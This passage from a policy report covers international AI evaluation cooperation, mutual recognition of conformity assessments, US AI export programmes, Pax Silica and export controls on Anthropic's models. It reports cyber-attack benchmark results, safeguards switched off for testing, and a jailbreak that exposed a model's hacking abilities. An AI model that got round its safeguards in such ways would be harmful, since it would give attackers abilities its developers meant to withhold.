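Several of these points would have prevented the confusion in the pilot exercise. None of them covers which benchmark to use or what score should cause concern.

The members also listed five questions they had not settled: whether every evaluation should start from a theory of how a capability could lead to harm, how flexible a common report template should be, what to test first when money is short, how much to publish, and how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it.

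Longer guidance followed in July, when the members met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, which test models on behalf of governments or businesses. Its most useful advice is that evaluators should always grade the models they compare in the same way, but whether they should also use the same prompts depends on the question. To find the limit of what a model can do, they may need to adapt the prompt to that model, in which case they should record each change and its effect. On this view, the American and British teams could both defend their SQuAD scores, but nobody should have presented the scores together without the prompts.

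The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American draft on benchmark tests. CAISI has evidently kept some influence over the Network's methods, even though the United States did not take part in two of the three exercises.

The guidance covers only automated tests that use existing benchmarks. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps a person do something, such as make a weapon. These are some of the tests a government would most want to see before a powerful model is released. The Network plans to work on agents next. Separately, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced on 24 November that CAISSI was seeking comments on draft guidance for uplift studies.

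Individual members have meanwhile proposed answers to three of the open questions. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises them. Canada's institute favours openness about aims and methods, but would withhold details such as data on biological weapons or ways around a model's safeguards. The French institute recommends first asking what decision a test will inform, then running cheap tests to see whether expensive ones are worthwhile. Singapore's institute wants evaluators to recreate the conditions in which people will use a product. This advice suits the hiring tool, because a test of the language model alone wouldn't show how the finished tool ranks applicants. These papers give each institute's own view and don't commit the others.

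### Dropping "safety" from the name

Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* that the Network was the latest of several bodies to drop "safety" from its name. Britain's and America's institutes had already done so.

The case for the change is that the members are best placed to work together on measurement, even when they disagree about how much risk to accept. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the aim as rigorous, comparable ways of evaluating capabilities and risks. The new name may also make it easier for the Trump administration to take part. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) presents CAISI's participation as serving the aims of the AI Action Plan, and an official would have found it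 hard to defend a "safety" network to the White House in those terms.

The argument against this approach is that a more accurate score doesn't tell a government whether a model is too dangerous to release. In 2024 the Network's members wanted to help minimise harm and develop shared ways of interpreting test results, but the July 2026 guidance expressly excludes interpretation. The guidance also concentrates on what models can do, whereas the 2025 agent exercise tested whether they would refuse to commit fraud. If the Network continues this way, its members could agree closely on a model's hacking score but have no common view of how to respond.

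The guidance does suggest a narrower focus, but it is the Network's first such document and, according to the text, later ones may cover the missing subjects. The Network's work on agents will be better evidence of its focus than its name is. Guidance on how agents misbehave, as well as how competent they are, would answer much of the objection.

### What the US and Britain have tested together

The American and British institutes have cooperated more closely with each other than through the Network. They published joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December, having had access to both models before the public did. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls the work joint, but MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes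 a more precise description, "separate but complementary tests". The institutes divided some of the work and compared findings. That saves effort, but it can't show whether two laboratories would get the same score, because both would have to run the same test.

The main joint evaluation the institutes have published since then is of a Chinese model, Kimi K3. Moonshot AI released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to make its weights public by 27 July. The institutes published their findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Publishing a joint report within a week is impressive, especially as the UK technology deal was still largely suspended.

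The institutes used ExploitBench, a public benchmark with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running its own code on the target. The strongest models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

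In a second test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven. That one-run difference is too small to show which of the two is better.

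The 8-point gap between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench is as large as the gap between institutes A and B, but it is easier to interpret because both models attempted the same tasks. However, there were only 41 tasks, and the institutes gave their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability an unusually wide margin of error because they based it on this benchmark alone.

For the comparison, the institutes switched off the American models' main safeguards to measure the most those models could do, but the public versions have the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The results therefore show that the American models are better at hacking, but not that an ordinary criminal would get more help from them.

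### How access limits what institutes share

CAISI depends on agreements with developers, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow for testing in classified settings. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none.

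These arrangements make CAISI's tests more informative but its results harder to share. A model without safeguards would be valuable to a thief, so a developer has good reason to limit who can use it. If CAISI runs a test in a classified setting, its Japanese or Kenyan counterpart may not be able to see the tasks, let alone repeat them. An institute with no agreement of its own has to wait until a model is on sale or its weights are public. The Network's pilot avoided this problem by using Llama, but open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones.

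Parallel agreements with a developer can help institutes test models jointly. IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft reached agreements with both CAISI and the British institute, and plans to share testing methods through the Network. If both agreements covered the same version of a model, the institutes could run a paired test on it without passing it between them.

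CAISI stopped publishing reports on models in June 2026. Unnamed sources told *The Wall Street Journal* that this was a pause while the government carried out Trump's executive order on AI security. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeats this account and describes a dispute within the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

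The argument for pausing publication is that a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers, and that the new classified tests needed clear disclosure rules. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, supported the National Security Agency's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. In his letter, reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he pointed out that CAISI's findings on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

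The Kimi K3 report came out about three weeks after Budd's letter, so the pause was not complete, but the report did not cover everything CAISI used to examine. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study both and publish evaluations "as appropriate". In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

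CAISI has continued to publish methods, including the chemistry benchmark in October and the draft on uplift studies in November, though its reports on named models have become rare. A foreign institute can copy a method, but it can't check whether it is applying the method as CAISI does without some of CAISI's results to compare with its own.

Britain publishes more but has less control over its access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, stress that AISI has no legal power to demand a model and depends on developers' goodwill. AISI also depends on Washington's goodwill. In September, the administration briefly asked developers to withhold new models from AISI because it wanted to make sure the models were secure before partners received them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold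 models from UK agency*.

By 1 December, AISI had published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that both models completed Zero Energy, a simulated attack on a company with valuable research. The institute had spent five months building the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in just over five hours. Once every leading model passes a test, it no longer shows which is most capable. If each government builds its own tests at this pace, they will all keep running out of useful ones, which is a strong practical reason to divide the work.

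Governments will probably share hacking tests only with their closest allies. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), Britain and Canada will explore coordinated evaluations and send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Six of the Network's ten members are outside it: the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. They may use the same methods as the British and American institutes without seeing the results that matter most for security.

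## Accepting another country's tests and certificates

A developer may have to pay for two tests even if institutes in two countries use the same method and get the same score, because neither country's regulator has to rely on the other country's test. Governments can change this by agreeing to accept each other's results. How much judgment a country gives up under such an agreement depends on what it accepts.

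| What the country accepts | What it still decides | Example with the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign test report | Whether the results meet its rules | Britain takes a Japanese laboratory's selection rates and applies its own limit |
| A foreign certificate | What its rules are, and whether to recall a product later | A Japanese assessor checks the tool against British rules, and Britain accepts the verdict |
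| A foreign law as equivalent | Whether that law is still strict enough | A tool that complies with Japanese law can go on sale in Britain |

Countries rarely accept each other's product rules. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) found only two examples, the EU and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. It also found more than 130 mutual recognition agreements (MRAs), which are less ambitious. Under an MRA, assessors in the exporting country check products against the importing country's rules, so neither country has to relax its rules.

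Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, describe mutual recognition as a transfer of regulatory authority from the country where a product is sold to the country it comes from. Governments negotiate mostly over the conditions they attach to that transfer.

### The US-EU agreement of 1998

The 1998 *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* between the European Community and the United States covers six product sectors, including telecommunications equipment. It expressly does not require either side to accept the other's standards.

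1. Each side names authorities to choose and supervise its assessors. The American ones are NIST and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).
2. These authorities check an American laboratory against EU rules, and the United States proposes it for a joint list. The EU has 60 days to respond, and can keep the laboratory off the list if it has documented evidence against it.
3. For the first 24 months, regulators read the foreign laboratories' reports but make their own decisions, within six weeks of receiving each report.
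4. After that, they accept a listed laboratory's results without assessing the product again.
5. Either side can challenge a listed laboratory in writing. If the joint committees can't settle the matter within about 20 days, the side that objected can have the laboratory suspended.

A foreign certificate allows a product onto the market, but regulators keep their power to ban or recall it if it is unsafe.

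Correia de Brito and colleagues found that only two of the six sectors were working in 2016, covering one-fifth of the trade the two sides had expected.

| Sector | American regulator | Position in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | FCC | In use |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | FCC | In use |
| Electrical safety | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Not working |
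| Recreational boats | Coast Guard | Not in operation since 2006 |
| Inspections of medicine factories | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Not working |
| Medical devices | FDA | Not working |

Telecommunications companies wanted the agreement, and the FCC had changed its certification system to allow for it. According to Nicolaidis and Shaffer, only the FCC could certify new equipment until 1998, when it began to let private laboratories do so. European laboratories could then certify equipment as American ones did.

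American companies had little to gain from mutual acceptance of electrical safety tests. They could already sell most electrical goods in Europe by declaring themselves that the goods met EU rules, while European companies needed a certificate from a laboratory that OSHA recognised. OSHA's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2008) reported 15 such laboratories, two of them based abroad. The recognised laboratories had no reason to want more competitors, and OSHA was reluctant to rely on assessors that European governments had chosen.

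An industry group asked OSHA to accept suppliers' declarations for computer equipment instead, and OSHA invited comments on the idea in 2005. The evidence on both sides was poor. An association of laboratories told OSHA that half of the computer and office products it surveyed had failed at first, but did not explain its methods. The industry group calculated a defect rate of 0.2% for American computer products, but independent laboratories had to approve the computers used in American workplaces, so the figure was not evidence about self-declaration. OSHA took no further action. In July 2007 the European Commission asked for the same change for all electrical equipment. OSHA sought comments again in its 2008 notice, then declined to change its rules in a 2010 notice of the same title. Orgalim (2023), which represents European engineering companies, was still asking the United States to recognize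 European assessors.

Many FDA staff also had private doubts about relying on European inspections, according to MD+DI, a trade magazine for makers of medical devices, although the agency's official position was that it might save time and travel. The two sides planned a three-year transition for medical devices, but a joint progress report by the FDA, NIST and the Commission shows that they were still in transition in the fourth year.

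*Transatlantic MRAs* (Pelkmans and Correia de Brito, 2015) traces part of the failure to the negotiations. To balance the deal, the EU had added three sectors in which its companies were competitive, and the problems accumulated in those sectors. The paper concludes that domestic regulators must be satisfied, during the talks and afterwards, that recognition won't weaken protection.

In 2017, the United States and the European Union replaced the annex on medicine factory inspections in their mutual recognition agreement. The FDA assessed each EU country's inspectors separately, and by July 2019 it had recognised those of all 28. Regulators also developed an alternative to the medical devices annex. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit of a manufacturer can serve the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States.

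### What the EU AI Act allows

The AI Act lets foreign assessors do some of the work of "notified bodies", the independent organisations that EU governments approve to assess high-risk products. According to the European Commission's *Article 39* page, the EU must have an agreement with the assessor's country, and the assessor must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure "an equivalent level of compliance". Those requirements cover independence, competence and liability insurance. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how these requirements vary with the kind of assessment.

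The Act's preamble favours such agreements. The passage quoted in *Article 39*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, supports recognising results from competent assessors wherever they are based.

Article 39 would do little for the developer in the running example. Under the Act, the provider of a hiring tool carries out its own assessment, so it needs no notified body, European or American. Notified bodies don't approve general-purpose models either. The article matters more for AI in products such as medical devices, and for some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits.

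The United States and the EU could add an AI annex to the 1998 agreement by exchanging letters, and the annex would take effect 30 days after both had completed their domestic procedures. But the Commission might want to settle older problems first. Its *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2019) acknowledged that the agreement did not function properly in every sector. It proposed a new agreement, on condition that public authorities effectively supervised the assessors on each side, but nothing has come of the proposal.

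Recognition can also end. In May 2021 the EU-Swiss agreement stopped covering medical devices, because the two sides had not updated it for new EU rules. The notice *EU-Switzerland* reports that Switzerland went on recognising existing certificates from EU assessors, though its authorities had no access to the EU's device database. Swiss manufacturers had to appoint representatives in the EU to keep selling there. A developer that relied on a similar agreement for AI would need a plan in case it ended.

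### Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001

Private networks already help certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI, gain acceptance abroad. A certification body audits the company. An accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent, using ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard on how to audit AI management systems. Accreditation bodies inspect each other through the International Accreditation Forum, and those that pass agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. Another network, ILAC, does the same for laboratories, and the two networks have agreed to merge.

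A bank in Toronto can therefore trust an Indian auditor's certificate without investigating the auditor. The bank should still check that the auditor's accreditation covers AI, and that the accreditation body has passed its peers' inspection for that kind of certificate. A company can also buy a certificate from an unaccredited auditor, which may look much like an accredited one.

Pelkmans and Correia de Brito found that private alternatives to the 1998 agreement were often cheaper and faster, with equally qualified assessors. But these alternatives don't bind governments. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its AI, so it can't replace a test of whether a model helps people make weapons.

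### Laws that accept compliance with another regime

A legislature can accept outside rules without any international agreement. California's SB 53 does this for incident reports, on these conditions:

- The state's Office of Emergency Services must designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document by adopting a regulation of its own.
- The federal document must set reporting requirements that are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, though it needn't require reports to California.
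- It must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
- The developer must tell the office that it intends to follow the federal document. If it then breaks the federal terms, it also breaks state law.

The clause doesn't remove California's duties to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and it doesn't cover foreign rules. Texas is more open to foreign frameworks, since a company can cite any internationally recognised one in its defence. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination named the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 in a similar defence, but the state replaced that law in May 2026.

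The best-known attempt at equivalence between the United States and the EU concerned privacy. Under the Safe Harbor arrangement of 2000, American companies could receive Europeans' personal data if they promised to follow agreed principles. Nicolaidis and Shaffer recount that European officials became more comfortable with the arrangement after meeting a private American certifier, BBB OnLine, and learning that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the companies' promises. The EU's highest court struck it down in 2015, after disclosures about American surveillance. An equivalence decision on AI could fail the same way if a court found that the foreign law protected people less than officials had assumed.

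### What acceptance could save

Suppose four markets each require a $2 million assessment of the developer's model. Without recognition, the developer pays 4 × $2 million = $8 million. If each of the three later markets accepts 70% of the first assessment, the developer pays for only the remaining 30% there:

$2 million + 3 × (0.30 × $2 million) = $3.8 million.

Accepting another country's tests and certificates saves $4.2 million, or slightly more than half the total cost. If one of the later markets accepts none of them, the total cost rises to $5.2 million. The $4.2 million saving hardly matters to a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, but it is 21% of revenue for a company that earns $20 million.

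The 70% is only an assumption. ECIPE, a Brussels trade think tank, cites studies suggesting that an agreement on conformity assessment could cut trade costs by 2% to 6%. That is far less than half, but trade costs also include things like transport and tariffs. A developer that sells a model over the internet has few of those other costs, so testing could be a larger share of its cost of entering a market.

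### Why governments hesitate

The United States has no federal safety test for AI that a foreign test could replace. The EU might let American assessors check products against the AI Act, but European assessors would gain no comparable work in return. The imbalance was reversed in electrical safety, where the United States had the stricter testing requirement. American companies gained little from recognition, and the electrical safety annex never worked. If the United States adopted a binding requirement for AI, each side could offer to accept the other's assessments.

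Confidential evidence is also a problem. Under the 1998 agreement, each side must protect the other's trade secrets, which is usually enough when the evidence is a telephone's design. Classified tests of a model's hacking ability are harder to rely on, because a Japanese regulator that receives only the score must either trust the American testers or run its own test.

Governments also disagree about who should pay when an assessor makes a mistake. The main text of the 1998 agreement contains no rule on compensating people harmed by a wrongly certified product. In the EU, for example, the German assessor TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly used industrial silicone in its breast implants. German courts rejected a patient's claim against the assessor, but a Paris appeals court found it negligent in 2021. Countries that recognise each other's AI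 assessors should decide in advance whose courts hear such claims and how much insurance an assessor needs.

Assessors also vary in competence. In the 1990s, European officials doubted American laboratories because the United States had no coordinated system for accrediting them, so NIST set up a programme to oversee them. It could set up a similar one for AI auditors, including those on California's planned register. Governments may also reject competent assessors because of who owns or controls them. In May 2025 the FCC voted to stop recognising laboratories that foreign adversaries such as China own or control.

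### The most lenient assessor

If every market accepts any assessor on a joint list, a developer only has to find one lenient assessor. The developer usually pays the assessor, so a strict one may lose customers. Under a mutual recognition agreement (MRA), all assessors apply the same rule, but some can test more thoroughly than others. Thoroughness can vary widely in AI testing, where a tester who tries three hundred ways of breaking a model's safeguards may succeed after one who tried only three found nothing.

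Consumer groups raised a similar concern about the 1998 agreement. TACD, a coalition of American and European groups, argued in its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) that looser oversight made it easier for industry to evade regulation. It opposed the medical devices annex because it handed public duties to private organisations abroad. It also warned that tying two countries' procedures together in an agreement could make standards harder to improve.

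The agreement is little evidence of whether the groups were right, since the annex they most disliked never worked. The implant scandal is stronger evidence for their view. PIP's certificate was valid throughout the EU, and the assessor, which announced its visits in advance, did not discover the fraud.

Nicolaidis and Shaffer propose continuous joint monitoring by regulators from both countries to prevent a race to the bottom. The 1998 agreement provides for regular audits of assessors and lets officials from the other side take part in the audits. A government could also choose the assessor, as California's officials might, so that a developer couldn't pick a lenient one.

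Regulators could also repeat some assessments at random. Suppose a lenient assessor wrongly passes ten models a year, and a repeat test always reveals the mistake. If regulators retest 10% of models, the assessor has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of getting through the year undetected. If they retest 20%, the chance falls to 11%. Retesting a sample costs much less than having every country test every model, but it would deter assessors only if regulators suspended those they caught.

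### Does any AI safety evaluation count abroad?

No published agreement requires one government to accept another's safety evaluation of an advanced AI model in place of its own. The closest wording is in Britain and Canada's plan for security standards that "enable recognition" of good practices, but the plan doesn't require either country to accept the other's tests.

Within the EU, a certificate from a notified body in one member state is valid in all the others. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems that need such a certificate begin in December 2027 at the earliest. Several countries already use the same audits of medical device makers, some of which sell AI software. But these audits examine a company's quality system, and regulators still decide separately whether to approve the software.

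A foreign evaluation can still serve as evidence. A developer can include the British institute's findings in the file it sends to the European Commission, and the Commission can decide how much weight to give them. Governments that want to go further could copy the transition period for telecommunications. For two years, regulators would read test reports from a few foreign institutes but make their own decisions within a fixed time. They would then know how often they had disagreed with each institute before promising to accept its verdicts.

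## Spreading standards through trade, exports and supply chains

A country can also adopt another country's standards by buying its products. Suppose the Kenyan government buys a complete American AI system for its civil service, including the hiring tool from the earlier example. The system comes with American access controls and keeps its security logs in an American format. Kenyan engineers learn to work with both, and when the government buys its next system, it will probably want one that is compatible with the first. After a few purchases, American practice has become normal in Kenya, although no Kenyan official has compared it with the alternatives.

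Governments can also use access to their markets and technology to spread standards, which puts more pressure on other countries. For example, a country may have to check its data centres' customers as Washington requires to get American chips, or soften a law that American companies dislike to get lower American tariffs.

The Trump administration uses both methods. In July 2025, Executive Order 14320 created an export programme as part of an effort to "ensure that American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", as quoted by CyberScoop.

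### The American AI Exports Program

The order required the Commerce Department to find groups of companies that could sell a "full stack", meaning everything a foreign buyer needs to run AI. The call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026) divided the stack into five layers and was open from 1 April to 30 June 2026.

| Layer | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers and cloud services | Commerce presumes the package has enough US content if that makes up at least 51% of the hardware's value |
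| Data pipelines and labelling | No supplier based in or controlled by a "country of concern", such as China |
| AI models | At least 51% American ownership, though an American company can instead deploy and support an open-weight model from elsewhere, except a country of concern |
| Security | Same as for data, plus a description of the security measures and the standards they meet |
| Applications, such as software for hospitals | Same as for data |

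An American company with experience abroad, the "anchor member", leads each consortium. The secretary of commerce chooses the packages after consulting the State, Energy and War Departments and the White House science office. Commerce designates any eligible proposal it considers to be in the national interest, without a quota or scoring formula. A proposal has a stronger case if American support could sway a buyer who is also considering Chinese technology.

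American officials then offer the designated packages to foreign governments and companies. The packages can also get referrals to federal lenders and faster export licence reviews, but designation does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a customer.

The U.S. Department of Commerce received 78 applications, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reported that Commerce named the first 33 consortia on 16 November. Several companies lead more than one consortium, so there are only 19 lead companies, according to *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (Free Press Journal). Commerce had planned to check each application within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days. Even a complete application filed on the last day should have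 had an answer by about 19 September, so the announcement came roughly two months late.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could become a way to approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. Salesforce's place on the list lends this concern some support, because the company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries and so it had little need for help finding foreign buyers. A better test is whether the programme wins customers who would otherwise have bought Chinese systems. It is too early to know, since Commerce named the consortia less than three weeks ago.

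Partner countries may worry that American packages will displace their own AI companies. Commerce's National Champions Initiative is meant to include those companies in the packages. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the model or the largest share of the hardware, but only in a package for its home country. A package for France might combine American chips with a model from the French developer Mistral AI, but the consortium couldn't sell it to Kenya on the same terms. As local companies supply more of a package, it becomes less clear which American standards come with it.

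The term "national champions" has caused some confusion. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* uses it for the American companies that Commerce was about to select, while the call for proposals uses "National Champion Enterprises" for foreign companies.

### What "standards" means in an exported package

The standards the call names are about cybersecurity. When assessing a package, Commerce considers whether its security measures are consistent with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing digital risks, or NIST Special Publication 800-53B, which sets baseline security and privacy controls for computer systems. A consortium can also use "comparable frameworks appropriate to the target markets".

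The conditions for AI models concern who owns the models, and don't require a developer to test its model for dangerous capabilities, follow the AI RMF or hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If the hiring tool were part of a package that met SP 800-53B in full, only authorised staff could open applicants' files and the system would record who had opened them, but the tool could still select applicants from group B about half as often as those from group A.

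Commerce started with cybersecurity for a practical reason. Those standards are mature and familiar to buyers, while NIST's work on standards for AI testing and agents is still at an early stage. But Commerce already has the AI RMF and its own testing centre, and it can modify the call by publishing a notice. It could therefore require each consortium to include a summary of its model's safety tests. Most large developers already publish such summaries, so this would take little extra work. A Kenyan official could then compare the results with those for a Chinese or European model.

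### Pax Silica and its three texts

The State Department's main contribution is Pax Silica, which deals with the materials, factories and networks that AI depends on. Seven countries signed the founding text in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea (Australia's Department of Industry, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). The think tank ITIF (2026) counted 25 signatories by August 2026.

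The group has grown quickly, partly because the *Pax Silica Declaration* contains only shared beliefs and intentions, with no deadlines or penalties. At a second summit on 25 June, a larger group signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which is mostly about growth. The San Francisco Declaration of November is about security, and fewer countries signed it.

| Text | Signatories | On supply chains | On AI models and AI rules |
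|---|---|---|---|
| Founding declaration, December 2025 | 7 at first, later about 25 | Cooperation on minerals, chips, energy, networks and investment security | One mention of "trustworthy systems"; models listed as part of the supply chain |
| AI Opportunity statement, June 2026 | 35 | Joint research on energy, minerals and chips | Support for "pro-innovation regulation", open and closed models, and joint exports of AI |
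| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | The US and nine partners | Joint action against economic coercion and disruption; protection of ports, energy and networks | Joint action against the theft and smuggling of AI technology |

None of the terms in the last column would require a government to test a model for dangerous capabilities or report an accident. The promise to prevent theft comes closest to a safety measure, because someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards. It does not protect the public from a model that its owner releases without enough testing.

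According to VOA (2026), the nine partners in San Francisco were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The EU, which had joined Pax Silica in June, was not among them.

Standards have started to spread through Pax Silica, but these also concern security. At the June summit, the Abu Dhabi company G42 proposed a system for continuously tracking where its American chips are and who is using them, and offered it as a model for other partner countries. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* reports that the system builds on an environment that incorporates NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls from which the 800-53B baselines come. The system would help Washington find out whether someone had diverted a chip to China, but it wouldn't show whether a model running on that chip was safe.

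Much of Pax Silica's other work is about logistics and investment. Under its Pax Pass project, officials would give AI goods faster, pre-approved passage through Panama. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reported in August that State had launched a programme to speed up such trade. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, considers Pax Silica the best available forum of its kind but found few tangible results after the second summit. He notes criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

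### The campaign against foreign data rules

American diplomats also try to stop other countries from adopting rules that would make American AI harder to sell. Reuters' *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026) describes a State Department cable dated 18 February and signed by Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The cable instructed diplomats to track and oppose proposed data localisation laws, which require companies to keep a country's data inside that country. Rubio argued that such laws raise costs and cybersecurity risks, limit AI and cloud services, and make censorship easier.

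The cable promoted an alternative, the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, which the United States, Japan, Canada and other countries founded in 2022. Under the forum's system, a company can obtain a certificate showing that it protects personal data according to common rules, wherever it stores the data. The cable also criticised the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts transfers of personal data abroad, as unnecessarily burdensome. State therefore favoured the privacy standard that makes it easier for American companies to process foreign data in the United States.

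Bert Hubert, a Dutch cloud expert and former member of the board overseeing his country's intelligence services, told Reuters that Washington used to woo European customers but now demands that they disregard their own privacy rules. His criticism goes a little too far, since a company with a forum certificate must still obey the GDPR. But a diplomat who opposes a country's privacy laws will find it harder to persuade its officials that American systems are safe for their citizens' data.

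### Trade pressure on the European Union

Besides lobbying the EU, the US has used tariffs to press it to change its digital laws. In August 2025, the two sides issued a joint statement that capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15%. They also promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", a phrase each side could interpret as it liked. The European Commission insisted that its digital laws were not part of the deal. That November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went to Brussels and linked lower tariffs on steel and aluminium to changes in those laws.

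The dispute escalated in December 2025, when the European Commission fined the social media company X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named SAP and Spotify among the possible targets. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the act, from entering the United States.

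As of June 2026, the US and the EU were still exploring whether to hold a formal technology dialogue. The EU joined Pax Silica the same month, but its digital laws remained in force. The EU did delay the AI Act's high-risk duties, but this is weak evidence that US pressure worked, because the supporting standards were late anyway. The duties on general-purpose models, which matter more to companies such as OpenAI and Google, stayed in place.

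Trade pressure is a crude way to align standards. An official who wants a lower steel tariff has a reason to drop a rule but not to replace it with a better one. Trade disputes can also delay technical work, as when a dispute over food standards and digital taxes held up work on testing methods in the suspended technology deal with Britain.

### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

Export controls let the government restrict an AI model without a safety law. On 12 June 2026, Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for all customers.

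Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The government acted after Amazon said it had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that would give users access to Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

Two weeks later, Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* describes a letter in which Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models and later ones.

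The controls worked quickly, and a government that believes a model is dangerous needs some way to stop its release. But the commitments in the letter don't include a test that a model must pass. A Japanese regulator who wanted to apply the same standard to the next model wouldn't know why Fable was unacceptable on 12 June and acceptable on 30 June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

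The timing was also awkward for State. At the second Pax Silica summit on 25 June, 35 governments and their partners discussed exporting American AI together while the ban still prevented all foreign customers from using Anthropic's most advanced models. When asked about this, a State Department representative said that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. The reply is true, but it leaves out what a foreign customer such as a hospital should do if a model it relies on is unavailable for 18 days.

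### The November rule on remote access to chips

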